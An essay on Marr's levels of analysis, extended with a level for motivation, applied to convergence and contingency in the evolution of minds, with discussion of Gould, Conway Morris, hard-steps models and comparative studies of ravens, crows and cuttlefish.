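# Levels at which independently produced minds could converge or diverge

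## What does it mean for two minds to be alike?

Two minds with separate origins can resemble each other in what they can do, how they compute it, what they are made of and what they want. They can be alike in one of these ways without being alike in the others. A schoolchild and a pocket calculator can both add, though they have almost nothing physical in common, and two chess players of equal strength may want different things from life. Psychologists who compare crows with apes therefore have to say which kind of likeness they mean, as does anyone who compares AI systems built by different teams or speculates about minds on other planets.

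An older dispute about evolution underlies these comparisons. One side stresses contingency, meaning that outcomes depend on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. The other points to convergence, in which separately produced systems develop a similar feature that they did not inherit or copy from a common source. Someone who claims that intelligence would or would not evolve again could mean any of the four kinds of likeness, and good evidence about one may be of little use in judging another.

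### Marr's three levels

The standard way to separate such claims comes from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision at MIT. In *Vision*, published in 1982 after his death, he argued that fully understanding any device that processes information requires answering three different kinds of question. He used a supermarket cash register as his example.

The top level, which Marr called computational theory, covers what the device computes and why. The register computes addition, which takes a pair of numbers such as 3 and 4 to the single number 7. Marr explained why it adds, and does not multiply, by the rules that people find reasonable for a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing. The order in which goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total, and neither does sorting them into two piles and paying for each pile separately. A customer who buys something and returns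 it for a refund has spent nothing overall. Marr took these rules to define addition. (Strictly, they also fit a register whose totals wrap round to zero, like the hours on a clock. One more rule excludes that: a dearer basket must stay the dearer one after the same item goes into both.)

The second level is the representation and the algorithm. An algorithm is the procedure a system uses to get from its inputs to its outputs, and a representation is an internal state that stands for something and that the algorithm uses. For example, thirty-seven can be written as 37, as XXXVII or, in binary, as 100101. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two. Binary does the reverse, and Roman numerals make multiplication difficult. The notation also limits the choice of algorithm. With Arabic numerals, a cash register can add the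 rightmost digits first and carry when the sum passes nine, but this method doesn't work with Roman numerals.

Implementation, the third level, is the physical parts and connections that carry out the algorithm. A register may store its digits as positions of a notched metal wheel or as electrical states in a circuit. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm with a brain and a pencil. Marr also gave the example of a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, that played noughts and crosses by a standard procedure that cannot lose.

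Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, stress that Marr's levels are ways of analysing one mechanism. They are not layers of size, like molecules, cells and organs. The division into three is not essential either, since Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had counted four levels, with one for mechanisms such as adders and memories and another for the hardware that realises them.

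McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, criticized Marr's scheme for combining two changes in each step down a level. He argued that the description becomes more detailed and also drops the context that gave each part its function. He thought that a real system might contain many nested layers of procedure, as a computer does when one program runs on top of another, and that only investigation could show how many. If he is right, nobody can say that two minds use "the same algorithm" without specifying how detailed the description is, because two programs can follow the same outline and differ in every subroutine.

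### Why a fourth level

Marr's top level includes a "why", but it is too narrow to cover goals. According to *Marr on computational-level theories* (Shagrir, 2010), it explains why the function that a system computes is appropriate for a given visual task. Bechtel and Shagrir extend the point beyond vision with a brainstem network that helps to control eye movements in cats, monkeys and goldfish. The network receives signals that encode the eye's velocity and produces signals that encode its position. It does this by integration, in effect adding up velocity over time. Integration is the right operation because the position of a real eye is the integral of its velocity, and factorising the numbers would leave the eye pointing in the wrong direction. This fully answers Marr's "why", and the answer doesn't depend on whether the cat's goal is to watch a mouse or find a way out of the room.

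Marr's three levels leave out motivation. We can show this by extending his cash register example. Suppose an honest shopkeeper and a cheat buy identical registers, and the cheat rings up a second packet of coffee whenever a customer looks distracted. Both machines add by the same procedure and with the same parts, and the rules of fair billing explain equally well why each performs addition. An engineer who examined the registers at all three levels would find no difference. The shopkeepers differ in what they want, and describing that difference requires a fourth level for motivation.

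In a similar example from McClamrock, the same air valve in a carburettor is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them, so its function depends on the larger system around it. The function of a capacity such as arithmetic, planning or vision depends in a comparable way on the agent that has it. The cash register comparison is imperfect because a register has no wants, while in an animal the parts that calculate and the parts that want belong to one brain. But an investigator can still ask about those parts separately.

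At the fourth level, we compare final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Instrumental goals, which an agent wants because they help towards something else, are a poor guide to final goals. Two shopkeepers may both want a full till at closing time, one to pay for a daughter's schooling and the other to bet on horses.

*Reinforcement learning with Marr* (Niv and Langdon, 2016) draws the line differently. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical signal called reward. The paper treats the optimisation of reward as Marr's computational level, which puts the aim of the whole agent at the top of his scheme and seems to make a fourth level unnecessary. This is a legitimate use of his terms, but it combines the aim of obtaining reward with what the reward is given for, and these can vary separately. Two agents may learn by the same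 rule and be equally good at obtaining reward, while one is rewarded for collecting coins and the other for leaving them where they are. That difference is too large to leave out of a comparison of minds.

A second complication is that goals affect the other levels. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes how an agent's goals and the representations it uses to pursue them shape each other. A thirsty animal might sort a landscape by distance from water and an overheated one by shade. Their difference in motivation would then also appear as a difference in representation, and an investigator may notice the difference in representation before suspecting one in motivation.

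For a whole mind, the counterpart of Marr's top level is capability, meaning what the mind can bring about or solve, regardless of its methods or goals. With the fourth level added, each level has its own test of sameness.

| Level | Question | Test of sameness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can it bring about or solve? | Same performance over a range of tasks |
| Algorithm and representation | By what procedure, and with what encodings? | Same intermediate steps and encodings |
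| Implementation | What physical parts carry this out? | Same parts and wiring |
| Motivation | What does it want for its own sake? | Same ranking of outcomes |

All of these tests need some tolerance and careful wording. For capability, the range of tasks matters. McClamrock remarks that an adding machine that goes wrong only on enormous numbers is still an adder for most purposes, while one that goes wrong anywhere above 7 probably is not. For motivation, selfish goals can be described in two ways. If Ann and Ben each want the last apple for themselves, they have the same goal when "myself" can refer to either of them. When the outcomes are described by name, as "Ann gets the apple" and "Ben gets the apple", they rank them in opposite orders, so agents who share a goal in the first sense may still conflict.

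### What one likeness implies about another

Two systems that run the same algorithm on the same representations must compute the same function, provided neither breaks down, because they go through the same steps from any given input to the same output. But two systems can compute the same function using different algorithms. To sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100, one pupil may add them one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both get 5,050, and they would agree for any other stopping point, but the second pupil never computes the first pupil's running totals.

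Marr's 1976 paper gives an engineering example, the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. A digital computer can compute it with a serial algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, while a laboratory with a laser and photographic plates can obtain it optically. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but which algorithm makes sense depends on the available equipment.

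A similar gap separates the algorithm from the hardware, as the Tinkertoy machine shows. Philosophers call this multiple realization, and they dispute how much of it real brains exhibit. The relation between Marr's levels therefore runs many to one as one goes up:

implementation → algorithm → function

Complete knowledge of a lower level and of what its states represent is enough to determine the level above. Knowledge of a higher level only narrows the level below to a set of candidates. That set may be small, because some algorithms suit some materials badly. A brain can easily have many connections because its wires can grow in three dimensions, and this favours algorithms that do many things at once. Conventional chips have more or less flat wiring, so engineers often do better with algorithms that take one step at a time. Constraints like these can make it reasonable to infer a lower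 level from a higher one, but such inferences are not valid in general.

To identify an algorithm, investigators therefore need more than a record of success, and response times and errors can help. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of solid shapes and asked whether the two shapes were the same. Response times rose linearly with the angle between the shapes, which suggested that people were mentally rotating one of them step by step, although this interpretation remained controversial. Errors are useful because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways near the limits of their performance. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for the same computational problem, matching the images from the left and right eyes. Experiments on human perception gave evidence against the first and some support for the second.

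Motivation has no clear place in the chain. The inference to shared motivation is strong at the bottom, because a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person would have the same dispositions to choose, and therefore the same goals as well as the same abilities.

Some philosophers would qualify the inference from physical sameness to shared goals. *Individualism, Computation and Perceptual Content* discusses the best-known reason, Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, where each of us has a molecule-for-molecule counterpart. The liquid in the lakes there looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, so a thirsty twin who asks for "water" is asking for a different substance. Tyler Burge argued on related grounds that many mental states, including the perceptual states in Marr's theory of vision, depend partly on the surroundings for their identity. Others argue that a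 capacity gets its purpose from the selection that shaped it, so a duplicate that came together by accident would lack that purpose. These arguments concern what the duplicate's wants are about. They give no reason to think that it would choose differently from the original if put in the original's place. The inference therefore holds provided that surroundings and past are the same too.

Two minds that share an algorithm also share goals if the algorithm covers the whole agent, including any stored values the agent uses to rank outcomes. If the algorithm covers only one faculty, such as depth vision or addition, their goals may differ.

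Two minds can have the same capabilities but different goals, just as a locksmith and a burglar can open the same doors. An agent's capabilities include many things it has no wish to do. A complete account of how an agent behaves in every possible situation would reveal far more about its goals than a list of its abilities, because it would include the agent's choices. Observers never have such an account, and a shopkeeper who plans to wait a year before cheating will behave like an honest one whenever anyone checks during that year. The orthogonality thesis in philosophy goes further and holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

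### Separate origins

A likeness between two minds, at any level, counts as convergence only if they arrived at it separately. For example, two firms that have no contact but devise the same method of carrying digits in their cash registers have converged, while a likeness between cash registers built to the same licensed design is the result of copying.

Independence is harder to define for living things, and Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, show that biologists define it differently. On the usual definition, a trait arose independently in two lineages unless both inherited it without a break from their common ancestor. A minority also require that the genes and developmental machinery behind the likeness not be inherited from a common ancestor. Other biologists keep the usual definition and add a separate term, parallelism, for similar changes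 that depend on the same inherited developmental parts.

Sticklebacks are a clear example of parallelism. In isolated glacial lakes, these fish have repeatedly evolved reduced pelvic armour by shutting down *Pitx1*, a gene they all inherited. The ear is a better example of convergence. Vertebrates and insects both evolved a drum-like organ that vibrates with sound, but Powell and Mariscal point out that it develops in radically different ways in the two groups. The distinction matters because the sticklebacks show what tends to happen to an animal that already has that gene, whereas the ears suggest that the physics of sound favours a drum even in animals with quite different body plans.

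Separate lineages nearly always share some inheritance, but this need not rule out convergence. Vertebrates and arthropods both use the gene *Pax-6* to start eye development. Powell and Mariscal argue that their complex eyes may still count as convergent, since *Pax-6* does not produce the particular arrangements of lens and retina for which we judge them alike. The same standard seems right for minds. Two minds are independently produced with respect to a feature if neither took it from the other or from a common source, and if no inherited part that they share accounts for the likeness. Two minds can therefore be independent in some features and not others, and independence comes in degrees.

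Crows and apes both inherited their nerve cells from a common ancestor that already had a brain. If both can plan, the circuits they use to do it may have evolved in parallel from the same ancestral parts, or convergently from different ones.

A mind on a planet where life had begun separately would share no ancestor with anything on Earth. Any likeness between it and a mind on Earth would be convergence in the strictest sense. This holds only if neither life nor information had passed between the planets.

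AI systems have no common ancestor in the biological sense, but two models that have similar network designs and learned from much the same human writing are alike partly for those reasons. Networks that start from different random settings and learn from separate data are closer to independent, though the people who built them usually have similar training and aims.

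## Which level do arguments about replaying evolution address?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known case for contingency in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He imagined rewinding the "tape of life" to an early point and letting it run again. He expected the replay to follow "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken".

His main evidence was the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossils in the Canadian Rockies from the Cambrian period, just over 500 million years ago. Its animals had a wide range of body plans, the basic layouts that distinguish an insect from a fish, for example. Many of these layouts soon disappeared. Gould argued that a biologist could not have picked out the survivors in advance, because neither complexity nor specialisation nor prominence in the ecosystem set them apart. He concluded that luck had decided much of the outcome. He took one survivor,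 a small, unremarkable swimmer called *Pikaia*, for an ancestor of the vertebrates, which would mean that there would have been no fish, birds or people if its line had died out.

Powell, Mikhalevich and Clayton point out in *Convergent minds* that the thesis was mainly about anatomy, particularly body plans. Gould thought the existing plans were a small sample of those that would have worked equally well. A body plan is not itself a feature of a mind, but it comes closest to the level of implementation because it determines where the nervous tissue lies and which limbs that tissue has to control. An insect's main nerve cord runs along its belly and ours runs along the back, but this difference alone doesn't determine what either animal can learn.

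Gould wrote that if the human mind came from only one of the possible sets of Cambrian survivors, "we would probably never arise again", even in a thousand replays. This is a reasonable inference about human beings, but it extends to intelligence in general only if no other lineage could have developed comparable abilities, and the Burgess fossils are not evidence for that.

Gould also accepted that physical laws constrain the general form of organisms, a concession his critics often overlook. But he thought these laws left "channels" that are "so broad relative to the details that fascinate us". A fast swimmer will probably be streamlined on any replay, and Gould could agree to that while denying that it would have a backbone or two pairs of fins.

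### The reply from repeated evolution

Simon Conway Morris, a British palaeontologist who had worked on the Burgess Shale, came to the opposite view. He collected cases in which separate lineages had arrived at similar features, and argued that evolution repeatedly produces the same solutions because few others work. *Eyes to See, Brains to Think*, a summary (posted online in 2024) of one of his 2006–2007 Gifford Lectures, starts with the camera eye, in which a single lens focuses an image onto a light-sensitive sheet. Humans and octopuses both have one. He counts at least seven separate origins for it, including one in a jellyfish, and at least four for the compound eye, which has many small units, as in a fly. He finds the same pattern in smell and echolocation.

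He then makes a much stronger suggestion, that minds may be "not only universal, but also the same". He thinks there is evidence of "fundamental equivalences of sensory perception", and that this implies "only one mentality" deeper in the nervous system.

Here the argument moves from abilities to mentality as a whole. A list of eyes is evidence about physical parts and what they enable an animal to do. Demonstrating equivalent perception would add evidence about representations. But "one mentality" would have to include what the animals want, and sense organs provide very little evidence about that. For example, a diver and an octopus may both see the same crab clearly, while the diver wants to photograph it and the octopus wants to eat it.

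Conway Morris also cites birds, especially crows, for their tool-making, song and social play. Tool-making is an ability, while play is closer to motivation because animals seem to do it for its own sake. But one shared activity is weak evidence for a single mentality.

In a later essay, *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence*, Conway Morris predicts that a rerun world would be "much the same" as ours and would contain something very like a human. He argues that mass extinctions hasten evolution's outcomes rather than change them. Mammals were already diversifying before the asteroid struck 66 million years ago, and he expects that a cooling climate would eventually have given them the advantage over the dinosaurs. He estimates that a mass extinction brings such outcomes forward by about 50 million years. Even if he is right, his scenario begins with mammals already in existence, so it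 doesn't test what would have followed from a different set of Cambrian survivors.

The same essay argues that a real cognitive gulf separates humans from apes and crows. This is hard to reconcile with "only one mentality" unless the shared mentality is so general that it leaves out whatever makes humans different.

### Contingency as a frequency

Gould and his critics often argued about different claims because "contingent" can mean several things. In *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*, McConwell and Currie describe two versions of the replay, taken from the philosopher John Beatty. In one, we change something early, such as the path of the asteroid, and see whether later history changes. In the other, we restart from exactly the same point and see whether the outcome differs anyway.

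Powell and Mariscal recast the dispute as one about how often a given outcome occurs across all the histories that the laws of nature allow. They call an outcome merely contingent if it depends on an event that might not have happened, however likely that event was. For example, a picnic in the Sahara depends on dry weather, which is very likely there. An outcome is radically contingent if it depends on events that would be absent from the vast majority of histories. Gould's thesis is that many important outcomes are radically contingent.

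On this definition, whether an outcome is contingent depends little on whether anyone could have predicted it. An observer tracking the asteroid could have foreseen the end of the dinosaurs, but the rise of mammals would still have depended on a rare event. How often an outcome occurs also depends on where the replay starts. Replays that start with complex animals might nearly always produce eyes, even if replays that start earlier hardly ever produce complex animals.

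A trait can be rare among lineages and still turn up in almost every history. Suppose that 500 lineages each have an independent 1 in 100 chance of evolving some trait. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

so the trait would appear in more than 99 histories out of 100, although about 495 of the 500 lineages would typically lack it. For this reason, Powell and Mariscal are not troubled by the fact that most lineages with simple eyespots have never evolved a lens. What matters for Gould's thesis is whether the trait appears at all in most histories.

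### When repetition counts as an experiment

Nobody can observe other histories of life, so defenders of convergence instead treat repeated evolution within our own history as a natural experiment, in which nature has already varied the conditions of interest. To test Gould's thesis, they need lineages that started with very different inherited machinery and still arrived at the same feature. Powell and Mariscal argue that such a case counts against Gould only if it supports three claims: that the problem the feature solves is widespread, that it has few solutions, and that natural selection can reach those solutions from very different starting points.

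Many well-known examples fail this test. *Anolis* lizards on separate Caribbean islands have repeatedly evolved similar forms suited to particular habitats, and several researchers took this as evidence against Gould. But every island started with much the same lizard, and separation by sea did not make the populations' development any less alike.

This is why parallelism, like that of the sticklebacks with their shared *Pitx1* gene, is weaker evidence than convergence between distant lineages. When close relatives repeat a change using the same inherited genes or pathways, their resemblance is evidence about their common ancestor but hardly any evidence about which solution works best. Gould expected such repetition. He cited crustaceans, which have several times turned their front walking legs into feeding limbs through the same inherited developmental pathways. He thought those pathways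 could easily have been different, and then this repetition would not have occurred.

The number of repetitions can therefore mislead. Insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than 70 times, but only because ants existed. A few cases in distantly related groups are better evidence, if they depend on something as general as the behaviour of light or sound, than dozens that depend on one peculiar kind of animal.

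Distance on the family tree is only a rough guide, because distantly related animals can share old genes, as vertebrates and arthropods share *Pax-6*. Not every internal bias is an accident of history. The hammerhead ribozyme, a small self-cutting RNA molecule, has evolved many times, quite possibly because of a bias built into how sequences produce structures. McConwell and Currie likewise hold that whether a case of convergence counts for or against Gould depends on the process that caused it.

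An ability that crows and apes share may show only how vertebrate brains tend to evolve, so octopuses are a more informative comparison. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) note in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that the last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was presumably a tiny marine worm with little intelligence.

Powell and Mariscal also describe a mixed case, in which evolution is repeatable within large groups but unpredictable across them. Once mammals exist, certain kinds of mammal may evolve repeatedly, as the similar forms of marsupials and placentals suggest. But whether mammals evolve at all may depend on events that would not occur in most histories. In that case, even many examples of convergence would be consistent with Gould's thesis.

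### How finely to describe an eye

How often a feature has evolved also depends on grain, or how finely we describe the feature when we compare two cases. For the eye, estimates exist at more than one grain.

| Description | Known separate origins |
|---|---|
| Image-forming organ | Perhaps 40, counting eyes alone |
| Camera eye | At least 7 |
| Camera eye with a vertebrate retina | 1 |

Mills and colleagues cite the figure of 40, and the seven is Conway Morris's count. The first row would grow if it included echolocation and the electric sense of some fish, which can also give an animal a picture of its surroundings. The last row describes the vertebrate eye, in which light has to pass through layers of nerve cells before it reaches the receptors, and the nerve fibres leave through a gap that causes a blind spot. An octopus has no such gap because its receptors are on the side facing the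 light and its fibres are behind them.

These counts come from different sources and may use different rules. In this table the number of separate origins falls as the description gets more specific, but it can also rise, because a feature that arose once can give rise to a more specific one several times. For example, land vertebrates inherited their forelimbs from a single ancestor, but forelimbs became wings three times, in pterosaurs, birds and bats. Two people who disagree about whether evolution repeated itself in the eye may both be right, if the one who says it did is thinking of image formation and the other is thinking of the retina.

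Grain also gives either side an easy way to win. A defender of convergence can choose a description so loose, such as "sensory apparatus", that nearly every animal fits it, while a defender of contingency can add detail until only one case is left. To guard against this, Powell and Mariscal rate each example on three scales:

- how specific the description is
- how independent the cases are of shared developmental machinery
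- how common the conditions are in which the feature would evolve.

Image-forming eyes do well on all three criteria. A camera eye is a fairly precise structure, distant lineages build it by different developmental routes, and light is available on a great many planets. Powell and Mariscal count these eyes among the strongest evidence against Gould, but they note that light-sensitive cells may have a single origin. We can therefore say only that complex eyes would probably evolve again in a world that already had such cells.

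Each level has its own coarse and fine descriptions, though grain is easy to confuse with level because a coarse description often concerns what something does and a fine one what it consists of. "Can count" and "can count to seven" both describe a capability, and "wants food" and "wants ripe figs more than termites" both describe motivation. Anyone who claims that minds converge therefore has to specify both the level and the grain. For example, animals elsewhere would plausibly want food, but that is hardly any evidence about whether their goals would resemble ours.

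### Repeatable cognition and contingent culture

In *Contingency and convergence*, Powell (2020) takes a position between the two camps. She argues that complex cognition is a repeatable outcome of evolution, but that the capacities behind cumulative culture are contingent and probably very rare. Culture is cumulative when each generation keeps and improves on the inventions of the last.

In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, she gave the main evidence for the first half. Brains evolved separately in arthropods, vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, each time in active animals that rely on vision. She thinks these lineages also came to perceive the world similarly, as a single space containing objects with properties. Bees, for instance, can learn the concept "same" with shapes and then apply it to smells. This is evidence about capability and, if she is right about perception,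 about representation at a coarse grain.

Repeated origins of intelligence also help with a selection effect. Anyone who asks how common intelligence is must live on a planet where it evolved at least once, so our own existence is little evidence of how likely it was to evolve. Each further origin adds evidence, because we could have asked the question without it. But these origins shared a planet and an ancestry, so they are better evidence about replays on Earth than about life elsewhere.

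Powell supports the contingent half of her view with evidence about timing. On her account, human culture began to build up perhaps hundreds of thousands of years after humans had language, cooperation and much else that it needs. For about 99 per cent of their existence, humans had roughly the same ecological impact as other social carnivores, and they could easily have died out. She infers that many unrelated developments had to come together by chance.

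Critics have questioned both parts. One objection is that she shows at most how lawlike processes could produce humanlike cognition, and leaves out evidence that they do not. Another is that she judges all minds by human standards, first looking for our abilities in other animals and then singling out the one they lack. The first objection has some force, since three lineages are a small sample. The second concerns grain, since "complex cognition" may seem to recur partly because we describe it in terms that suit us. Several preconditions of culture, including tool use and social learning, have appeared in other lineages. Humans may simply have been the first to combine them all, in which case their being alone so far is weak evidence that culture is improbable.

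Powell's examples show how little we can learn about motives from behaviour that evolved more than once. Ants and humans both dispose of their dead, which helps prevent disease. Humans do it with rituals and beliefs about the sacred, while ants presumably have no such beliefs. Powell regards the shared function as the trait that evolved twice, and the rest as the means each lineage happened to have available. She treats social norms the same way, since ant colonies also enforce rules on their members. This is a sound way to study functions, but it deliberately sets aside what the animals want, and humans and ants may dispose of their dead without having any goal in common.

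### Are the steps to intelligence hard?

Another way to estimate how likely intelligent life was is to consider how long it took to appear. Mills and colleagues trace this argument to the physicist Brandon Carter, who noticed in 1983 that humans had arrived about halfway through the Sun's expected life of some 10 billion years. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, Carter reasoned, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. It would be a strange coincidence if intelligence usually took about as long to evolve as a star lasts, since the two timescales have no obvious connection. He preferred a third possibility, that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, so only a few lucky planets produce observers in time.

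On his model, the luck consists in passing through one or more "hard steps", each with an expected waiting time that is long compared with the time available. The chance of completing *n* such steps by time *t* is then roughly proportional to *tⁿ*. If we consider only the planets that succeed before a deadline *T*, the chance that they have finished by time *t* is

(*t*/*T*)ⁿ

and the average finishing time is *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way to the deadline. With one hard step the average is halfway, and with five it is five sixths of the way. Carter therefore proposed only one or two steps. Later estimates suggest that Earth will become uninhabitable, at least for most plants, in 1 to 1.9 billion years, which puts our arrival at 70 to 80 per cent of the available time and fits a larger number.

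The most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have arisen only once, so people usually infer that each was improbable. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations in their reassessment, published in *Science Advances* in February 2025. The first organisms to take a step may have occupied the available niche, or changed the planet so much that no others could take the same step. Early life, for example, eventually filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. Alternatively, the step may have happened several times, but only one lineage survived.

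An amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how easily such evidence could vanish. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic organelles from bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. *Paulinella* acquired its own from different bacteria between 90 and 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably not know about this second acquisition.

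Mills and colleagues suggest that humans arrived late because the planet took a long time to become suitable for them and some of their forerunners. They present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter. *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a reply on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, argues that a model with roughly three to nine hard steps still explains most of the facts reasonably well. Both sides accept that there are single surviving lineages but disagree about what produced them. A single known origin is weak evidence either way, but a second independent origin would be strong evidence that a step was not so hard.

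Both sides are arguing about capability. By intelligence they mean the ability to build a technological civilisation, and some researchers who search for extraterrestrial life have defined it as the ability to build radio telescopes. One civilisation might build them to study the stars and another to watch for enemy ships, and both would count as intelligent by this definition. The first four steps concern only the cells and bodies that a mind like ours needed first.

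### How both camps can be right

Suppose a replay of evolution produced a tool-using species with eight arms, no bones and a ring-shaped brain. Gould would be right about the body plan, and Conway Morris would be right that complex problem-solving evolves again. Their claims conflict only if one of them extends his to a level or degree of detail that his evidence doesn't cover. Gould did this when he generalized from vertebrates to minds, and Conway Morris did it when he generalized from eyes to a single mentality.

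Suppose also that members of this species cared nothing for their young or for one another's company, and wanted above all to arrange shells in spirals. Little in either man's evidence would have led us to expect this or rule it out. Fossils preserve skeletons and the shapes of braincases, and catalogues of convergence consist mostly of organs and abilities, so neither shows what an animal wanted for its own sake.

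| Argument | Level its evidence reaches | Levels on which it is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Gould's replay | Implementation, indirectly, through body plans | Capability; algorithm and representation; motivation |
| Conway Morris on repeated evolution | Implementation, for sense organs; capability, for skills such as tool-making | Algorithm, for the most part; motivation, apart from a hint in play |
| Powell and Mariscal on natural experiments | Implementation, through organs such as eyes; the method could apply to any level | Algorithm and representation; motivation |
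| Powell on cognition and culture | Capability; representation at a coarse grain; implementation, in that brains recur | Algorithm in any detail; motivation |
| Carter's hard steps and the reassessment by Mills and colleagues | Capability, and the biological conditions for it | Algorithm and representation; implementation of minds; motivation |

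## When two species pass the same test, have they solved it in the same way?

Ravens score much like apes on many tests of problem-solving, and cuttlefish can remember which food they found in which place. The ancestors of birds and mammals diverged roughly 300 million years ago, and cuttlefish are far more distant relatives of both. Results like these are good evidence that capability converges, but they don't show whether the animals use the same algorithm. To find out, researchers have to study the animals' mistakes or record from the nerve cells involved.

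### Ravens, apes and cuttlefish

Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) report the broadest comparison of a bird with apes in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. They gave eight hand-raised ravens fifteen tasks adapted from a battery that Esther Herrmann and colleagues had used in a 2007 study of children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orang-utans. In one task, an experimenter hid food under one of three cups and then swapped the cups. In another, the bird heard food rattle in a cup and had to infer where it was. The social tasks included following a person's gaze and using a pointing finger as a clue. The ravens answered with their beaks instead of their hands, which the apes had used. The ravens took the tests at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months old, except for one bird that stopped cooperating during the second round.

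The study's statistical model estimates how each ape species compared with the ravens on tasks where the chance of a lucky guess is known. The estimates below are converted into ratios of the odds of a correct choice, where 1 would mean equal performance.

| Kind of task | Chimpanzees relative to ravens | Orang-utans relative to ravens |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Quantities | 1.4 | 1.1 |
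| Space | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Communication | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Reading intentions | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The ravens and apes differed clearly only on spatial tasks. Pika and colleagues judged the ravens similar to the apes on quantities and intentions and slightly below them on causes and communication, but with only eight birds these estimates are imprecise. For cause and effect, the chimpanzees' ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.5. The test of whether the gap between species varied with the kind of task gave a *P* value of 0.059, which Pika and colleagues call significant although it is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. These results are good evidence that ravens can do many of the things apes can, but weaker evidence that they do them equally well.

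The ravens' spatial result is odd, because ravens hide food and find it again. Pika and colleagues suggest that the ravens may have seen the experimenter as a rival for the food. In another study, four parrot species did even worse on the same battery, performing at chance overall, although parrots have impressed researchers in other work. Unlike the parrots, the ravens were tested by the people who had raised them by hand. So a score may depend on an animal's relationship with the tester as well as on its abilities.

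Corvids, the family that includes ravens, crows and jays, do well on tests of object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist. In a hard version, an experimenter puts food under a small cup, moves the cup behind a screen and leaves the food there. To pass, the animal has to look behind the screen, though it never saw the food there. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) reports that some great apes, parrots and corvids have all reached the stage this version tests, the sixth and highest on a standard scale. At an earlier stage, animals and human infants often make the A-not-B error. After finding an object several times at place A, they keep searching there even when they have just watched someone hide it at place B.

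Researchers have also found memory for particular events in cuttlefish, which are very distant relatives of the apes. In 2021, Alexandra Schnell and colleagues reported on 24 cuttlefish, half of them about a year old and half about two, which is old for a cuttlefish. The animals learned that pieces of prawn would return to one marked place after an hour, and that live shrimp, which they preferred, would return to another after three hours. The places changed from day to day, so a cuttlefish had to remember what it had found, where, and how long ago. Both age groups succeeded. A year earlier, Pauline Billard, Nicola Clayton and Christelle Jozet-Alves had reported that cuttlefish can also remember whether they saw or smelled an item.

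In humans, remembering how one came to know something is part of episodic memory, the ability to re-experience events from one's own past. Psychologists call the animal version "episodic-like" because a cuttlefish's choice between two feeding places cannot show that it relives its last meal. In *Time in mind*, Pendleton and Clayton (2026) think the findings in corvids and cephalopods suggest that such abilities evolved widely, but leave open whether similar pressures produced them in each group.

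Pika and colleagues, who studied ravens, also warn that similar behaviour need not reflect similar cognitive mechanisms, especially in complex abilities such as cooperation or tool use. Such abilities draw on several simpler ones, which two species may rely on in different proportions.

### Inferring an algorithm from its failures

Suppose two animals both reliably choose the larger of two piles of nuts, but one counts the nuts and the other judges the overall amount. The counter should find 7 against 8 about as easy as 1 against 2, as long as it can count that high. The estimator should find 10 against 20 quite easy but 7 against 8 much harder, because those piles are nearly equal. A test with mostly easy pairs would give both animals the same score, but comparing their errors on each pair would tell them apart.

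Psychologists call such characteristic weaknesses signature limits. In 2018, Christoph Völter and colleagues proposed that researchers comparing species start with tasks that reveal these limits, then check that differences between individuals are reliable and show up across several tasks.

Balakhonov and Rose (2017), in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, tested crows' working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. Their method was close enough to that of an earlier experiment on monkeys to compare the two species' failures as well as their successes. A crow saw between two and five coloured squares on a screen. The squares vanished briefly and came back with one colour changed, and the crow earned a reward by pecking the changed square. Two carrion crows trained for about ten months and then completed an average of 681 trials a day for ten days. In the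 table below, the last column is the number of squares multiplied by the crows' average score, a rough estimate of how many squares they remembered.

| Squares shown | Crow FRN | Crow JRO | Random pecking | Squares remembered, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 82% | 82% | 33% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 74% | 78% | 25% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 56% | 57% | 20% | 2.8 |

Balakhonov and Rose calculated that the crows remembered 3.1 squares out of four, within the range for monkeys and healthy people, and put the limit at about four. The number means little in isolation, because other studies have put macaques at two or four and pigeons at one or two, depending on the task and the analysis.

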